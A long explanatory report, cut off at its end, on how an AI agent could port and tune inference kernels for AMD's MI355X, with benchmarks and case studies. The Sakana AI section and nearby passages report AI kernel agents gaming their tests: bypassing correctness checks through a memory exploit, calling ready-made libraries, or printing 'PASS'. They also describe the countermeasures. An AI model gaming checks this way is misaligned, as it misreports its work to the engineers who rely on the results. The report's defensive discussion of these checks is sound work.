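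Prompt processing is also useful commercially, because a company can serve the two stages separately and use different chips for each. Nvidia has announced the Groq 3 LPX chip for part of decode, and AMD has made a deal with the chip company Cerebras to split the work this way. Anthropic could in principle read prompts on MI355Xs and write the answers on chips it already uses. Nvidia's open-source library for moving caches between machines added code for AMD's GPUs in June 2026 and already had code for Trainium. The receiving chip would still have to handle the cache's layout and number format, and Anthropic would have to check that small rounding differences did no harm. It would also be paying for the MI355X's fast memory, which prompt processing uses relatively little.

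The share of the work this would cover depends on the requests. Suppose the imaginary model gets prompts of 8,192 tokens, writes answers of 1,024 tokens, and serves 64 users at once in decode. Each prompt takes about 0.33 seconds of the chip's time and each answer about 0.2, so prompt processing accounts for roughly 60%. With one user at a time, it would account for less than 3%.

Agents have much longer prompts because they send the model their whole history of instructions, code and results at every step. Shan and colleagues recorded about three months of their own use of coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The median request had a prompt of 140,000 tokens and an answer of 396. Most of each prompt repeats the one before it, so a service that kept every cache could have reused 99.2% of the tokens in the median request, leaving only about 1,100 to process. On the same assumptions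 as before, prompt processing would then take a little over a third of the chip's time, compared with 99% if the service had kept no caches. Real services can't keep every cache, so their share falls somewhere in between.

### What could "useful performance" mean?

Anthropic's phrase might mean that the model ran correctly, that it used a reasonable share of the chip's speed, or that it ran cheaply enough to serve customers.

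Correctness alone would be a low bar, because a correct kernel can still be thousands of times slower than a tuned one. AMD wrote a deliberately simple 8-bit matrix-multiplication kernel for the MI355X that gives correct answers but reached only 1.15 trillion operations a second. AMD's tuned library reached about 2,750 trillion on matrices of the same size and 3,130 trillion on larger ones. The imaginary model would take 23 minutes to process an 8,000-token prompt at the simple kernel's speed and half a second at the library's best speed.

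Whole models can start out almost as badly. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* describes a first working run in which eight users shared eight chips and each received 2.4 tokens a second. At that rate, a 1,024-token answer would have taken about seven minutes. SemiAnalysis did not consider this usable for serving, and AMD's engineers raised the throughput 110-fold over the next 26 days.

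Besides publishing accuracy tests, Anthropic could show that the model ran correctly by comparing its predictions on AMD's chips with its predictions on other chips. The model predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, so one long prompt provides thousands of predictions to compare.

Calculating the share of peak speed requires the number of prompt tokens per second per chip. Utilisation is that number times two operations for each weight the model uses, divided by the chip's peak. The imaginary model could read at most 25,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 would be 40%. No real model reaches 100%. *Posts by Evan Masters* distinguishes the theoretical peak of AMD's chips from the highest speed they can sustain and the speed they typically reach. AMD's tuned library managed 55% to 63% of the peak in the tests above, and Gray's attention kernel reached about 60% on Trainium2 after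 careful tuning. By those standards, 40% for a whole model after three days would be excellent, while 5% would leave most of the tuning still to do.

This seems the most natural reading of Anthropic's phrase. Brown's graph tracked performance over the weekend, so someone was measuring speed, not just whether the model ran.

General throughput figures can mislead here because they often count both prompt processing and generation. AMD's result for Kimi was 5,369.6 tokens a second per chip, with 128 users sharing four chips and receiving 19.2 tokens a second each. Each chip therefore generated only about 614 tokens a second, and nearly all the other tokens counted were prompt tokens.

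The cost of processing prompts depends on the chip's price as well as its speed. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200 Inference Evaluation* (2026) combines measured throughput with the hourly price of renting each GPU. If an MI355X cost $3 an hour, for example, and processed 10,000 prompt tokens a second, a million tokens would cost about 8 cents. At 1,000 a second, they would cost 83 cents. Anthropic would have to compare that with the cost on its other chips, while keeping the wait for the first token of the answer short enough for users.

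The threshold also depends on how scarce chips are. A company with plenty of Nvidia GPUs would have little reason to run a model on AMD's at twice the cost per token, but a company turning customers away for lack of chips might find the same performance very useful.

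## How can an AI agent write and tune kernels by itself?

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running tools and code and reacting to the results. It tunes a kernel much as an engineer would: it changes the code, checks that the answers are still right, measures the speed, and keeps the change if it helped. Anthropic has not described the process Claude followed on the MI355X, but AMD has published a detailed account of its own agent for this job, GEAK (Generating Efficient AI-Centric Kernels). The loop in AMD's *GEAK v4* (2026) goes roughly like this:

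1. Run the existing software and save its outputs and times as a baseline.
2. Run it again under a profiler, a tool that records how long each kernel takes and what slows it down.
3. Choose the operation where a better kernel would save the most time.
4. Write a new kernel for that operation, or port one from another chip.
5. Compile it and fix any errors.
6. Compare its output with a trusted version's on the same inputs.
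7. Time it.
8. Keep the new kernel if it is correct and faster, otherwise go back to the old one. Then profile again, because a different operation may now be the slowest.

On a chip where nothing runs yet, the baseline can be a simple, slow version of each operation, checked against outputs saved from another chip.

Choosing which kernel to optimize matters because speeding up one that takes 2% of the running time can never save more than 2%. GEAK multiplies each kernel's share of the running time by its expected speedup and starts with the kernel that has the highest result. Making a kernel that takes 60% of the time just 1.15 times as fast saves almost 8% of the total, while making a 2% kernel five times as fast saves only 1.6%.

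### One operation, six attempts

Suppose an agent is working on a step that normalises each row of an 8,192 by 8,192 table, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix of the same size. The existing software normalises the rows with eight small kernels, which take 0.40 milliseconds in total, and the multiplication takes another 0.92 milliseconds. All times in this example are illustrative.

| Attempt | Change | Output check | Time | Decision |
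|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Eight small kernels, then the multiplication | | 1.32 ms | |
| 1 | Combine the eight small kernels into one | Passes | 0.97 ms | Keep |
| 2 | Normalise inside the multiplication kernel | Passes | 1.10 ms | Discard |
| 3 | Multiply first and normalise the result | Fails | | Repair |
| 4 | Same, with totals in 32 bits until the end | Passes | 0.94 ms | Keep |
| 5 | New tile size and loading order | Fails for 8,200 rows | 0.72 ms | Repair |
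| 6 | Same, with a guard for the last rows | Passes | 0.72 ms | Keep |

Attempt 2 avoids writing the normalised table to main memory. But with tiles 256 columns wide, 32 groups of arithmetic units use the same row, and each has to normalise it separately. The profiler shows the matrix cores waiting for this extra work.

Attempt 3 multiplies first and divides the result afterwards. This works because normalising divides every number in a row by the same divisor. Normalisation also multiplies each column by a learned weight, but the software can build these weights into the weight matrix once, when the model loads. A small kernel then only has to calculate 8,192 divisors. The attempt fails because the main kernel converts its totals to a 16-bit format before dividing them, and some of the totals are larger than 65,504, the largest number in that format. Keeping them in 32 bits for longer solves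 the problem.

Attempt 5 is much faster, but it overwrites whatever is stored after the table, because 8,200 rows is not a multiple of 256 and the last tile extends past the end. A test with only 8,192 rows would have missed this bug.

The step now takes 45% less time. If it originally took 30% of the model's running time, the whole model takes about 14% less.

The output check has to allow for rounding, which changed in nearly every attempt. A common rule accepts a number if it differs from the trusted value by no more than *a* + *r* × |trusted value|. With *r* at 1% and *a* at 0.001, a trusted value of 2 allows anything from 1.979 to 2.021. The fixed part, *a*, handles answers near zero, where a harmless rounding difference can be a large percentage. If the tolerance is too strict, the agent throws away good kernels, and if it is too loose, real mistakes get through. One sensible way to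 set it is to calculate the answer in a more precise format, measure how far the trusted kernel's output is from it, and require the new kernel's output to be about as close.

GEAK's real changes can be just as small. In one case, it changed an attention kernel that processes prompts for MiniMax M3, a Chinese open model in which each token attends only to selected blocks of 128 earlier tokens. The old kernel handled each block whole. GEAK's version splits the block into smaller pieces that suit AMD's matrix cores and carries running totals from one piece to the next, so the result is the same apart from rounding. In another kernel, used for decode, GEAK replaced matrix-core operations on a single-column matrix with ordinary multiplication and addition. On eight MI355Xs, the two changes roughly halved the median wait for the first token.

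### Why the loop suits agents

A kernel that runs in under a millisecond is quick to test. If writing, compiling and checking a version takes ten minutes, one agent can make 360 attempts between Friday evening and Monday morning. Most will fail, but a failure does little harm because the agent can go back to the last good version. Shan and colleagues, who use agents to get new models running on AMD's chips, credit the agents' "grit" more than their intelligence.

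The agent also gets a clear score, in milliseconds. In *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents*, an interview by Bronsdon (2026), Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice-president for AI software, says he thinks such clear signals are why AI advanced in coding before other fields. Porting a kernel has a further advantage because the old version shows which calculation to do and supplies the right answers for the tests.

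Several agents can try different ideas at once. In each round, GEAK picks two or three directions, such as a different algorithm or better use of memory, and gives each to an agent with its own copy of the code. Another agent then tries to combine the successful changes. More searching usually helps. In AMD's tests on important kernels from real models, the average speedup rose from 1.30 times after 47 minutes to 1.51 times after 104 minutes.

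The supply of GPUs limits how much kernel work agents can do. Two kernels running on one GPU slow each other down and make the timings unreliable, so GEAK makes its agents take turns. Shan and colleagues write that an AMD engineer working on large-scale inference used to need a couple of machines, but can now have dozens of agents that all need somewhere to test their code. They consider AMD's shortage of GPUs for its own developers one of the main risks to its software.

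### Code the agent can read

The reason a kernel is slow is often not obvious from its code. For example, the compiler may have run out of registers and moved some values to much slower memory. Since AMD's compiler is open source, an agent can read it to find out why this happened, then rewrite the kernel or even change the compiler. Nvidia publishes many fast kernels too, but its main maths library and the last stage of its compiler are closed, so an agent has to work out what they do by experimenting with them.

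Open code also makes it easier to repair faults that involve several programs. When a new model crashed on AMD's chips, Shan and colleagues had an agent trace the error into the open-source serving software and write a fix, with some guidance from the team. One such fix made MiniMax M3's 8-bit key-value cache work on older AMD GPUs. Claude was probably also trained on a good deal of AMD's public code, so it would already have learned common ways to write these kernels.

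### What is known about Claude's weekend

Brown's anecdote gives few details of how the engineer set Claude up. The "/goal" command that Shan and colleagues mention suggests the engineer gave Claude a goal to pursue over many steps without new instructions after each one.

The rising performance graph is consistent with a loop like AMD's. If the software keeps only faster versions, a graph of the best result so far can't go down, even if most attempts are poor.

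Anthropic hasn't said who wrote the tests, how closely the outputs had to match, or whether Claude timed single kernels or the whole model. It is also unclear whether Claude used any of AMD's tools for agents. AMD announced its main collection of them after that weekend, at the event where Brown told the story, but parts of it had already been public for some time.

### AMD's tools for agents

GEAK is one part of Hyperloom, an open-source system that tunes a whole model. AMD's *Hyperloom* describes a cycle of profiling, analysis, planning, optimisation and validation. A program called TraceLens finds the slow kernels and estimates how fast they could run on the hardware. GEAK works on individual kernels, while another agent, Arbor, searches for improvements across the model. A program called Magpie runs the tests and timings.

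The user installs Hyperloom inside a coding agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or OpenAI's Codex, and types a request like "Optimize Minimax M3 MXFP8 with Hyperloom". Hyperloom works until it reaches a time limit, then writes a report on what it changed. AMD says this cuts the time to optimise a model from weeks to hours.

In GEAK, an ordinary program decides when to start another round, when to run a test and when to stop. It calls a language model only for work that needs judgement, such as planning or writing code. Most of AMD's published tests used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so AMD was already using Claude to tune its GPUs.

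AMD has also made the rest of ROCm easier for agents to use. AMD's *ROCm.AI* describes short commands for installing the software, diagnosing faults and serving a model, which a coding agent can run with the user's permission. In August 2026, ROCm 10 added more Skills, AMD's term for instructions that give a coding agent AMD-specific advice and tested procedures. According to Bronsdon's summary of the September interview, a developer can now ask Claude Code or Codex to install ROCm and then serve a model, and the agent reads the documentation and resolves the dependencies itself.

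Elangovan also said that AMD had used Hyperloom's approach to optimise 14,000 models in one pass, when it had enough computing power, and that experiments can run while the user sleeps. The summary doesn't give the speedups. Many of the models may have had similar designs, in which case one good kernel could have improved hundreds at once.

These tools cover a different part of onboarding than Brown's story does. Hyperloom speeds up models that already run in vLLM or SGLang, while Claude first had to get Anthropic's own inference software working on AMD's chips.

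### How the loop goes wrong

The loop can only be as good as its tests, and it is easy to test the wrong matrix sizes. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck*, an account by engineers from AMD and the company Embedded LLM, gives an example from MiniMax M3, whose attention layers have 64 parallel parts for queries but only four for keys and values. When the engineers split the model across eight chips, each chip got eight query parts, but the four key and value parts could not be divided by eight, so the chips held copies. As a result, one matrix was 1,536 columns wide on each chip, more than an eighth of its full width. Anyone who had divided the published dimensions by eight would have tuned the kernel for the wrong size.

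GEAK avoids this by recording the sizes and data that kernels receive while the model is serving requests. But the recording has to include enough different situations, or it will miss faults like the one that affected DeepSeek-R1 only at 64 requests.

Numerical errors are harder to catch because each one may be within the tolerance. MiniMax M3 has 60 layers. If each layer adds an error of 0.1% in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically about 0.8%. If a kernel always rounds down, the errors all point the same way and add up to about 6%. These estimates are simplified, because in a real model normalisation shrinks some errors and other steps enlarge them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to another expert, which changes the result abruptly.

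That is why engineers test the complete model as well as each kernel. GSM8K, the school mathematics test that AMD and many others use, has 1,319 questions. At a score of 95%, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the test will catch a badly broken kernel but can easily miss one that makes the model slightly worse. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to each token is far more sensitive.

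Even a large error may not affect speed. The vLLM engineers found such an error when they ran prompt processing and decode on separate machines. The software assumed that every layer stored its key-value cache in the same layout, which was wrong for MiniMax M3. The cache transfer finished and the speed looked normal, but the model answered fewer than one in a thousand mathematics questions correctly.

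Timings can be wrong too. The CPU starts a kernel on the GPU without waiting for it to finish, so a test that doesn't add a wait stops timing after a few microseconds, while the kernel is still running. Repeating a test on the same data can also make a kernel look too fast. The example's 134-megabyte table could stay in the MI355X's 256-megabyte cache between runs, whereas in a real model other layers would usually have pushed it out.

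Sometimes the timing is accurate, but the new code never ran. The vLLM engineers at first credited part of a speedup to a method that compresses messages between chips to 4 bits. They had switched it on, but it applied only to messages of at least 16 megabytes, and theirs were about 1.5 megabytes, so they withdrew the claim. Shan and colleagues report that GEAK had a similar fault and sometimes timed the original kernel instead of the agent's.

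A real improvement to one kernel may also speed up the model only slightly. One change by the vLLM engineers made a kernel up to 48.9% faster but the whole service only about 3.3% faster.

### The Sakana AI case

An agent that tries hundreds of versions may also find a mistake in the test. This happened to Sakana AI, a Japanese company, in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to turn PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels, then repeatedly changed the kernels and kept the best. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they bypassed the check for correct answers.

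Sakana admitted the problem within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes its statement that the system had found a "memory exploit" that let it avoid the check in some cases. Such a flaw can be very simple. Suppose the test runs the trusted kernel, then frees the memory that holds its answer, and the new kernel happens to get the same memory for its own output. A kernel that does nothing would then appear to give the right answer almost instantly. A search that rewards speed will favour such a kernel as soon as it finds one, even if no one told the system to cheat.

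Filling the memory with meaningless values before each test prevents that trick. Comparing the measured time with the chip's physical limits catches many others. At the MI355X's peak 16-bit speed, the multiplication in the example takes at least 0.44 milliseconds, so if a kernel appears to finish in 0.1 milliseconds, either the kernel or the timing is wrong.

Developers of kernel agents have since added stronger checks. GEAK's agents can't change the reference answers or see the history of the code. GEAK also never relies on an agent's own report of a speedup; a separate agent applies the change to a clean copy and measures it again. Shan and colleagues describe further precautions in AMD's tools, which undo any edits an agent makes to the test files and look for code that simply prints "PASS" or calls a ready-made library when the task was to write a kernel.

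*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) puts competing agents in isolated workspaces and judges them all with the same tests. Keeping some tests hidden also helps, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this to detect when agents improve their score without improving the code.

Mathematical proof could eventually replace some of this testing. A proof can cover every input, including sizes that nobody thought to test. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that TensorLean, a system from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, proved 83 of 149 kernels correct and exposed 38 bugs. But TensorLean works on PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs, so it would need adapting before it could check kernels for the MI355X.

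### What people still do

In some projects, an engineer still directs every round of tuning. In *Performance Profiling on AMD GPUs*, Sitaraman (2026) used a profiler and an AI coding assistant to improve a kernel for an older AMD GPU. The assistant mainly sped up each experiment. Hyperloom doesn't need anyone to direct each round, so people do their work at the beginning and the end.

Someone first has to decide what the agent should improve. The vLLM engineers' first attempt at running MiniMax M3's two stages on separate machines produced a respectable 2,085 tokens a second per chip, counting prompts and answers, but the median user waited 223 seconds for the first word. An agent that saw only the throughput figure would have had no reason to shorten the wait. A later arrangement cut it to 1.3 seconds at half the number of simultaneous requests, but each answer then appeared more slowly.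 Whether a service should prefer a shorter wait or faster answers depends on its customers.

People also have to decide which shortcuts are legitimate, because measuring speed can't settle that. In MiniMax M3, neighbouring layers often select nearly the same blocks of text, so the software can save time by letting several layers share one selection. One SemiAnalysis benchmark forbids this because it skips some of the model's computation, while another allows it.

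Then someone has to build the tests, or at least check them. GEAK can write its own tests if it finds none, according to AMD's *GEAK V3*, but an agent that misunderstands an operation may make the same mistake in the test as in the kernel. Elangovan, who runs 10 to 12 Claude Code agents at a time, told the podcast Chain of Thought in April 2026 that testing is "the new code review". Anthropic already had standards for comparing its models on different chips, so it may have finished much of this work before Claude's three days began. That would make Brown's "basically no human intervention" easier to believe, but it would also mean a company without such tests couldn't expect the same result.

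Finally, a person decides when to stop. Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300* (2025) points out that even a 1% gain can save a lot of money for a service as large as ChatGPT. It may therefore be worth letting agents search for weeks. A person also decides whether fixing a known fault is a priority. AMD traced the drop in DeepSeek-R1's score at 64 requests to rare numerical cases, but declined to prioritize a fix.

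## What do other tests show about AI-written kernels?

Researchers outside Anthropic have tested AI-written kernels since early 2025, and their results depend heavily on what they compare the kernels with. By mid-2026, the best systems nearly always wrote correct kernels and often beat the default software, but they still struggled to match expert-tuned kernels, especially in the heavy arithmetic that dominates prompt processing.

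### KernelBench's first scores

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives language models 250 tasks. In each task, the model receives PyTorch code and must write a faster version that gives the same results, usually by replacing PyTorch's kernels with new ones. A hundred tasks contain a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Another hundred contain a short sequence of operations that one kernel could carry out. The remaining 50 are complete neural networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

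A test program runs both versions on five sets of random inputs, compares their outputs and measures how long each version takes. The main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new code is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch. Suppose a model writes correct code for 60 out of 100 tasks, and that code is faster than PyTorch on 20 of them and more than twice as fast on 5. Its fast_0 is 60%, its fast_1 is 20% and its fast_2 is 5%.

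The first scores were low. With one attempt per task on an Nvidia L40S GPU, OpenAI's o1 beat PyTorch on 10% of the single operations, 24% of the sequences and 12% of the networks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 10%, 7% and 2%. Many kernels were wrong, with reasoning models like o1 failing on up to 55% of tasks and the other models on more than 70%.

When the models received error messages and timings and could try again, the best scores rose sharply, to 43%, 72% and 18%.

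### Where KernelBench stands in 2026

The best AI systems now write correct kernels for nearly all KernelBench tasks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in May 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 98.4% of the tasks within five attempts, without feedback between them. Systems that do get feedback have reached 100% on all or part of the benchmark. One of them, STARK, also produced kernels that ran faster than PyTorch on every sequence of operations, with an average speedup of 2.69 times, according to a comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026).

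However, the standard benchmark makes PyTorch look slower than it usually is. Its tasks use 32-bit numbers, which recent Nvidia GPUs can shorten to a format called TF32 and multiply on their matrix cores up to eight times as fast. A programmer can turn this on with one line of code, but the benchmark leaves it off, so a model could get credit for a large speedup just by turning it on.

Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for PyTorch too. They also added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs, which caught some kernels that only worked on the original test data. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch, although its kernels were still faster on 53% of the tasks. None of the seven models beat PyTorch on average.

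GPT-5.5 did better with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the matrix cores by default. Its code for sequences of operations was then 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's. This result is probably more relevant, since large language models rarely run in 32 bits. But Zhang and colleagues didn't use PyTorch's compiler, which can combine such operations automatically, so PyTorch users might get some of that speedup by turning it on.

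### Why a large speedup can mean little

A speedup is a ratio, so a slow baseline increases it just as much as a fast kernel does. An agent could make AMD's deliberately simple matrix-multiplication kernel 1,000 times as fast, and it would still run at less than half the speed of AMD's tuned library.

Ordinary PyTorch code is a better baseline than that, but it often runs small operations separately. Combining them made the normalisation step in the earlier example eight times as fast. A company whose library already had a combined kernel would gain nothing from the agent's work.

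Ordinary averages can also exaggerate speedups. If an agent makes one kernel nine times as fast and leaves three others unchanged, the ordinary average speedup is 3, but the geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is only about 1.7. The geometric mean suits ratios better because a kernel that becomes twice as fast and one that becomes half as fast cancel out. Zhang and colleagues used it for the figures above.

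### Tests on AMD's GPUs

AMD has run some of the most relevant tests. In the AgentKernelArena benchmark, Younesian and colleagues gave general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, 196 tasks on the older MI300X. Each agent had an hour per task and was told to write up to three versions of the kernel. AMD also tested the third version of its own agent, GEAK, on the MI355X, partly with tasks from the same benchmark.

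| Test | GPU | Code the agent started from | Tasks | Best speedup (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agents | MI300X | PyTorch | 24 | 4.64× |
| General agents | MI300X | HIP kernels | 24 | 3.31× |
| General agents | MI300X | Triton kernels | 148 | 1.31× |
| GEAK | MI355X | HIP kernels | 16 | 3.02× |
| GEAK | MI355X | Triton kernels | 17 | 2.22× |
| GEAK | MI355X | FlyDSL kernels | 12 | 1.06× |

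The quality of the starting code explains much of the difference. Younesian and colleagues had a language model help write the starting kernels for the general agents' HIP tasks, then reviewed them by hand. Most of the Triton kernels came from vLLM, which companies use to serve models, and the best agent typically gained 31% on them. GEAK gained only 6% on the FlyDSL kernels, probably because AMD's engineers had already tuned them.

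One of GEAK's largest speedups was measured against a weak baseline. GEAK made a kernel for laser-scanner data 14.46 times as fast, but the original used a single thread to check all the points one after another. GPUs are built to run many threads at once, and GEAK's main change was to divide the points among them.

Younesian and colleagues later compared GEAK with general agents on 44 tasks, including four from rocPRIM, AMD's library of basic parallel operations. GEAK achieved an average speedup of 9.04 times on the HIP kernels but only 1.20 times on rocPRIM. The other agents did worse on both.

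Correctness was high in the main test, and several agents passed every task in a category. But the kernels agents wrote from PyTorch code often failed on input sizes the agents hadn't seen. Depending on the agent, 60% to 90% of the results were correct on those sizes, compared with 91% to 99% for the Triton kernels. This matters for prompt processing because prompts vary in length.

AMD has also reported gains for complete models. A better attention kernel from GEAK made DeepSeek V4 2.10 times as fast on eight MI355Xs with 32 simultaneous requests. In AMD's entry for MLPerf, an industry speed competition, GEAK's attention kernel improved the result for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B by 8% to 10%. AMD's engineers had probably tuned the competition entry heavily, while software for a new model tends to have more obvious faults left to fix.

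### Comparisons with kernels in daily use

A port to a new chip is worth using only if its kernels perform reasonably close to expert-written ones. Two studies in 2026 directly compared AI-written kernels with expert ones.

Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba recorded which operations the company's AI services spent their time on, then turned 30 of them into a test with 440 combinations of operation and input size (*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, 2026). The study calls its main chip only "XPU-A", but it is almost certainly an AMD GPU, because the kernels used for comparison came mostly from AMD's AITER library and the agents had to write in FlyDSL.

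Claude Opus 4.7 produced correct results in 92% of cases. On the median operation it got right, its code ran at 0.99 times the speed of the kernel Alibaba was using, compared with 0.85 times for GPT-5.5. Taken alone, these results would suggest that Claude had nearly caught up with the experts by the spring.

The results change when each operation counts in proportion to its running time. Attention accounted for 36% of that time, and the top five operations for 64%. Yang and colleagues compared each kernel with the fastest time that the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth allow. On the weighted measure, GPT-5.5 reached 10.7% of this limit and Opus 4.7 reached 5.9%. By comparison, AMD's tuned library reached 55% to 63% of the MI355X's peak in the matrix multiplications described earlier.

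The agents did much worse on operations limited by arithmetic than on those limited by memory. Opus 4.7's median was about 21% of the limit for memory-bound operations and 0.9% for arithmetic-bound ones. GPT-5.5 reached 7.4% on arithmetic-bound operations. Prompt processing consists largely of arithmetic-bound work, so this is the strongest evidence against assuming that Claude's kernels were fast. At 7.4% of the MI355X's peak, the imaginary model with 100 billion weights would read about 1,850 prompt tokens a second, compared with a theoretical maximum of 25,000.

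But Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They chose FlyDSL because the models had seen almost none of it in training, and they hid the existing kernels. In a smaller follow-up, they gave agents profiling results, 298 files of example kernels and 244 documents about GPU tuning. One model's kernels rose from 28% to 42% of the limit and beat Alibaba's own kernels on both attention operations tested. Claude may have had similar help from AMD's public code and Anthropic's kernels for other chips.

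The study also found that some agents passed tests by calling PyTorch or one of AMD's ready-made kernels, without writing much kernel code themselves. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, was correct in 84.8% of cases, but FlyDSL code accounted for only 43.8% of its running time. That might satisfy a company that just wants a working model. If Claude did the same, it would weaken Anthropic's claim that Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernels, unless "ported" includes connecting existing AMD kernels to Anthropic's software.

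### What happens inside a complete model

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on Nvidia's B200 against the expert kernels in vLLM and similar software. When each kernel ran by itself, four of the agents achieved speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times, depending on the agent and the size of the task.

Then Oliaro and colleagues put the winning kernels into 11 complete models, including language, image and protein-folding models. Only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Many of the others conflicted with PyTorch's compiler or crashed on input sizes that the separate tests had missed. Some ran without errors but ruined the output. One set of kernels passed every separate test, yet made an image generator produce only textures.

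Kernels could also interfere with one another. Among layers that were correct and fast on their own, 37% gave wrong results once the smaller kernels inside them were also AI-written. The agents did better when they rewrote each layer with the new kernels already in place.

After removing the faulty kernels, Oliaro and colleagues measured speedups of at most 1.25 times across the models, and the language models stayed within 6% of their original speed. Matching the experts that closely would be an excellent result for someone porting a model. But these agents started with a model that already ran, and the original kernel replaced any new one that failed. An agent working on a new chip may have no original to fall back on.

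Claude Code and a system called KDA used the same Claude model, but KDA added planning and review. Claude Code's kernels were as fast as KDA's or faster when each ran alone, but KDA's ended up working in all 11 models, compared with 6 for Claude Code. A test of Claude with one set of tools is therefore only limited evidence of what Anthropic's engineers could get from it with another.

### Kernel agents at Meta and Google

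Meta uses an agent called KernelEvolve to write kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips. Most of the work is for models that choose which ads to show. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent passed all 250 KernelBench tasks, made kernels up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch versions, and cut development time from weeks to hours. The largest speedup is measured against a default baseline, so it doesn't show how the kernels compare with an expert's.

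KernelEvolve's result is less striking but closer to Anthropic's case. It wrote 160 standard PyTorch operations for three hardware platforms, and all 480 versions were correct. One platform was Meta's MTIA chip. Models can't have learned much about MTIA from public code, so Meta lets the agent consult the chip's documentation. If an agent can write correct kernels for a chip that is largely unknown outside Meta, it should be able to do so for the MI355X, whose software is mostly public.

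Meta's experience also shows why a correct but fairly slow kernel could be better than none. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for even one step in preparing the data, Meta may have to run that part on separate servers. In one example, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with the separate servers and at least 61 without them.

Meta has reported gains for whole models too. daily.dev's *KernelEvolve*, a summary of a Meta blog post, reports that the advertising model Andromeda can handle more than 60% more requests on Nvidia GPUs, and that training on MTIA became more than 25% faster. These gains are more impressive than the figure of 17, because Meta was already running such models at enormous scale and had strong reasons to tune them.

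Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with an evolutionary search, was compared with a stronger baseline from the start. In 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to choose tile sizes for a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini on TPUs. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than it did with rules designed by Google's experts, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. This is good evidence that AI can improve on expert work, but AlphaEvolve was tuning a kernel that people had already written for that chip.

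Companies choose which successes to publish, and outsiders can't easily check them. Oliaro and colleagues left AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve out of their comparison partly because neither system is public.

### Moving a whole model to another chip

Few studies cover the task Anthropic described. The closest is *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026), which presents MetaInfer, an agent system for running new models on existing accelerators. MetaInfer identifies which parts of a model the serving software can't handle, chooses between existing kernels and new ones, changes the software and its settings, and starts tuning once the model gives correct answers.

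The study describes three cases on Nvidia's A800 and the K100AI, an accelerator from the Chinese company Hygon. They include repairing a failed deployment and moving a model between different kinds of chip. These cases are much closer to onboarding than tests of single kernels are, because the agent has to deal with the key-value cache, the division of the model across chips and the rest of the serving software. But three cases can't establish how often the method works. MetaInfer also builds on public serving software, whereas Anthropic had to port its own.

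*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, reports that there, too, many of the hardest faults were silent numerical errors. It recommends trying each new version on a small share of real traffic, in addition to the usual comparisons with a trusted version. An agent can do the comparisons quickly but still has to wait for real users to send unusual requests.

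### How plausible are the three days?

Writing correct kernels for one model in three days seems quite plausible. Oliaro and colleagues divide GLM-5.2, a large Chinese language model, into 43 operations and layers that an agent can work on separately. Three of their agents spent a median of 6 to 12 hours on each task. At that rate, the whole model would take about 260 to 520 hours of agent time, so four to eight agents in parallel could finish in 72 hours. The agents spent most of that time trying to beat expert kernels on an Nvidia chip, and merely getting a kernel to work should usually be faster, but fitting the kernels together would take extra time.

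A single agent might also finish in three days if it wrote simple kernels first and tuned only the few that took most of the running time. AMD's libraries could supply fast matrix multiplications from the start, which would avoid much of the work that agents do worst. Claude could then have reached a useful speed without matching AMD's experts. That would fit the rising graph Brown described, though "close to 100%" would be a more generous figure for Claude's share of the kernels, since AMD's libraries would have supplied some of them.

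It's less likely that Claude reached expert speed throughout the model in three days. The models in these tests often fell far short of expert speed on arithmetic-bound work, and even fast kernels regularly failed when combined. But none of the tests included Mythos Preview, which may well have been better than any of the models tested, and most gave the agents less time or less help than Anthropic could have given.

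The tests also can't show how much the engineer did, how fast the finished model was or how many agents Anthropic used. An outside team could answer some of these questions for another model by taking serving software that has never run on AMD's chips and asking an agent to port it to the MI355X. The team would need to publish the logs. It would also need to compare the result with the same model running in a tuned version of vLLM or SGLang, because almost any agent would look good in a comparison with the first version that ran.

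## How long does this work take people?

Published accounts of similar work range from a two-week project by two engineers at Modular to a much larger one at Meta, whose paper has 58 authors. Most of the difference comes from how much software each team already had and how fast the result had to run. Six to 12 months is believable for moving a large company's own inference software to an unfamiliar chip. But that probably covers much more work than Claude did in three days, so dividing one time by the other exaggerates the speedup.

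### Modular's two weeks

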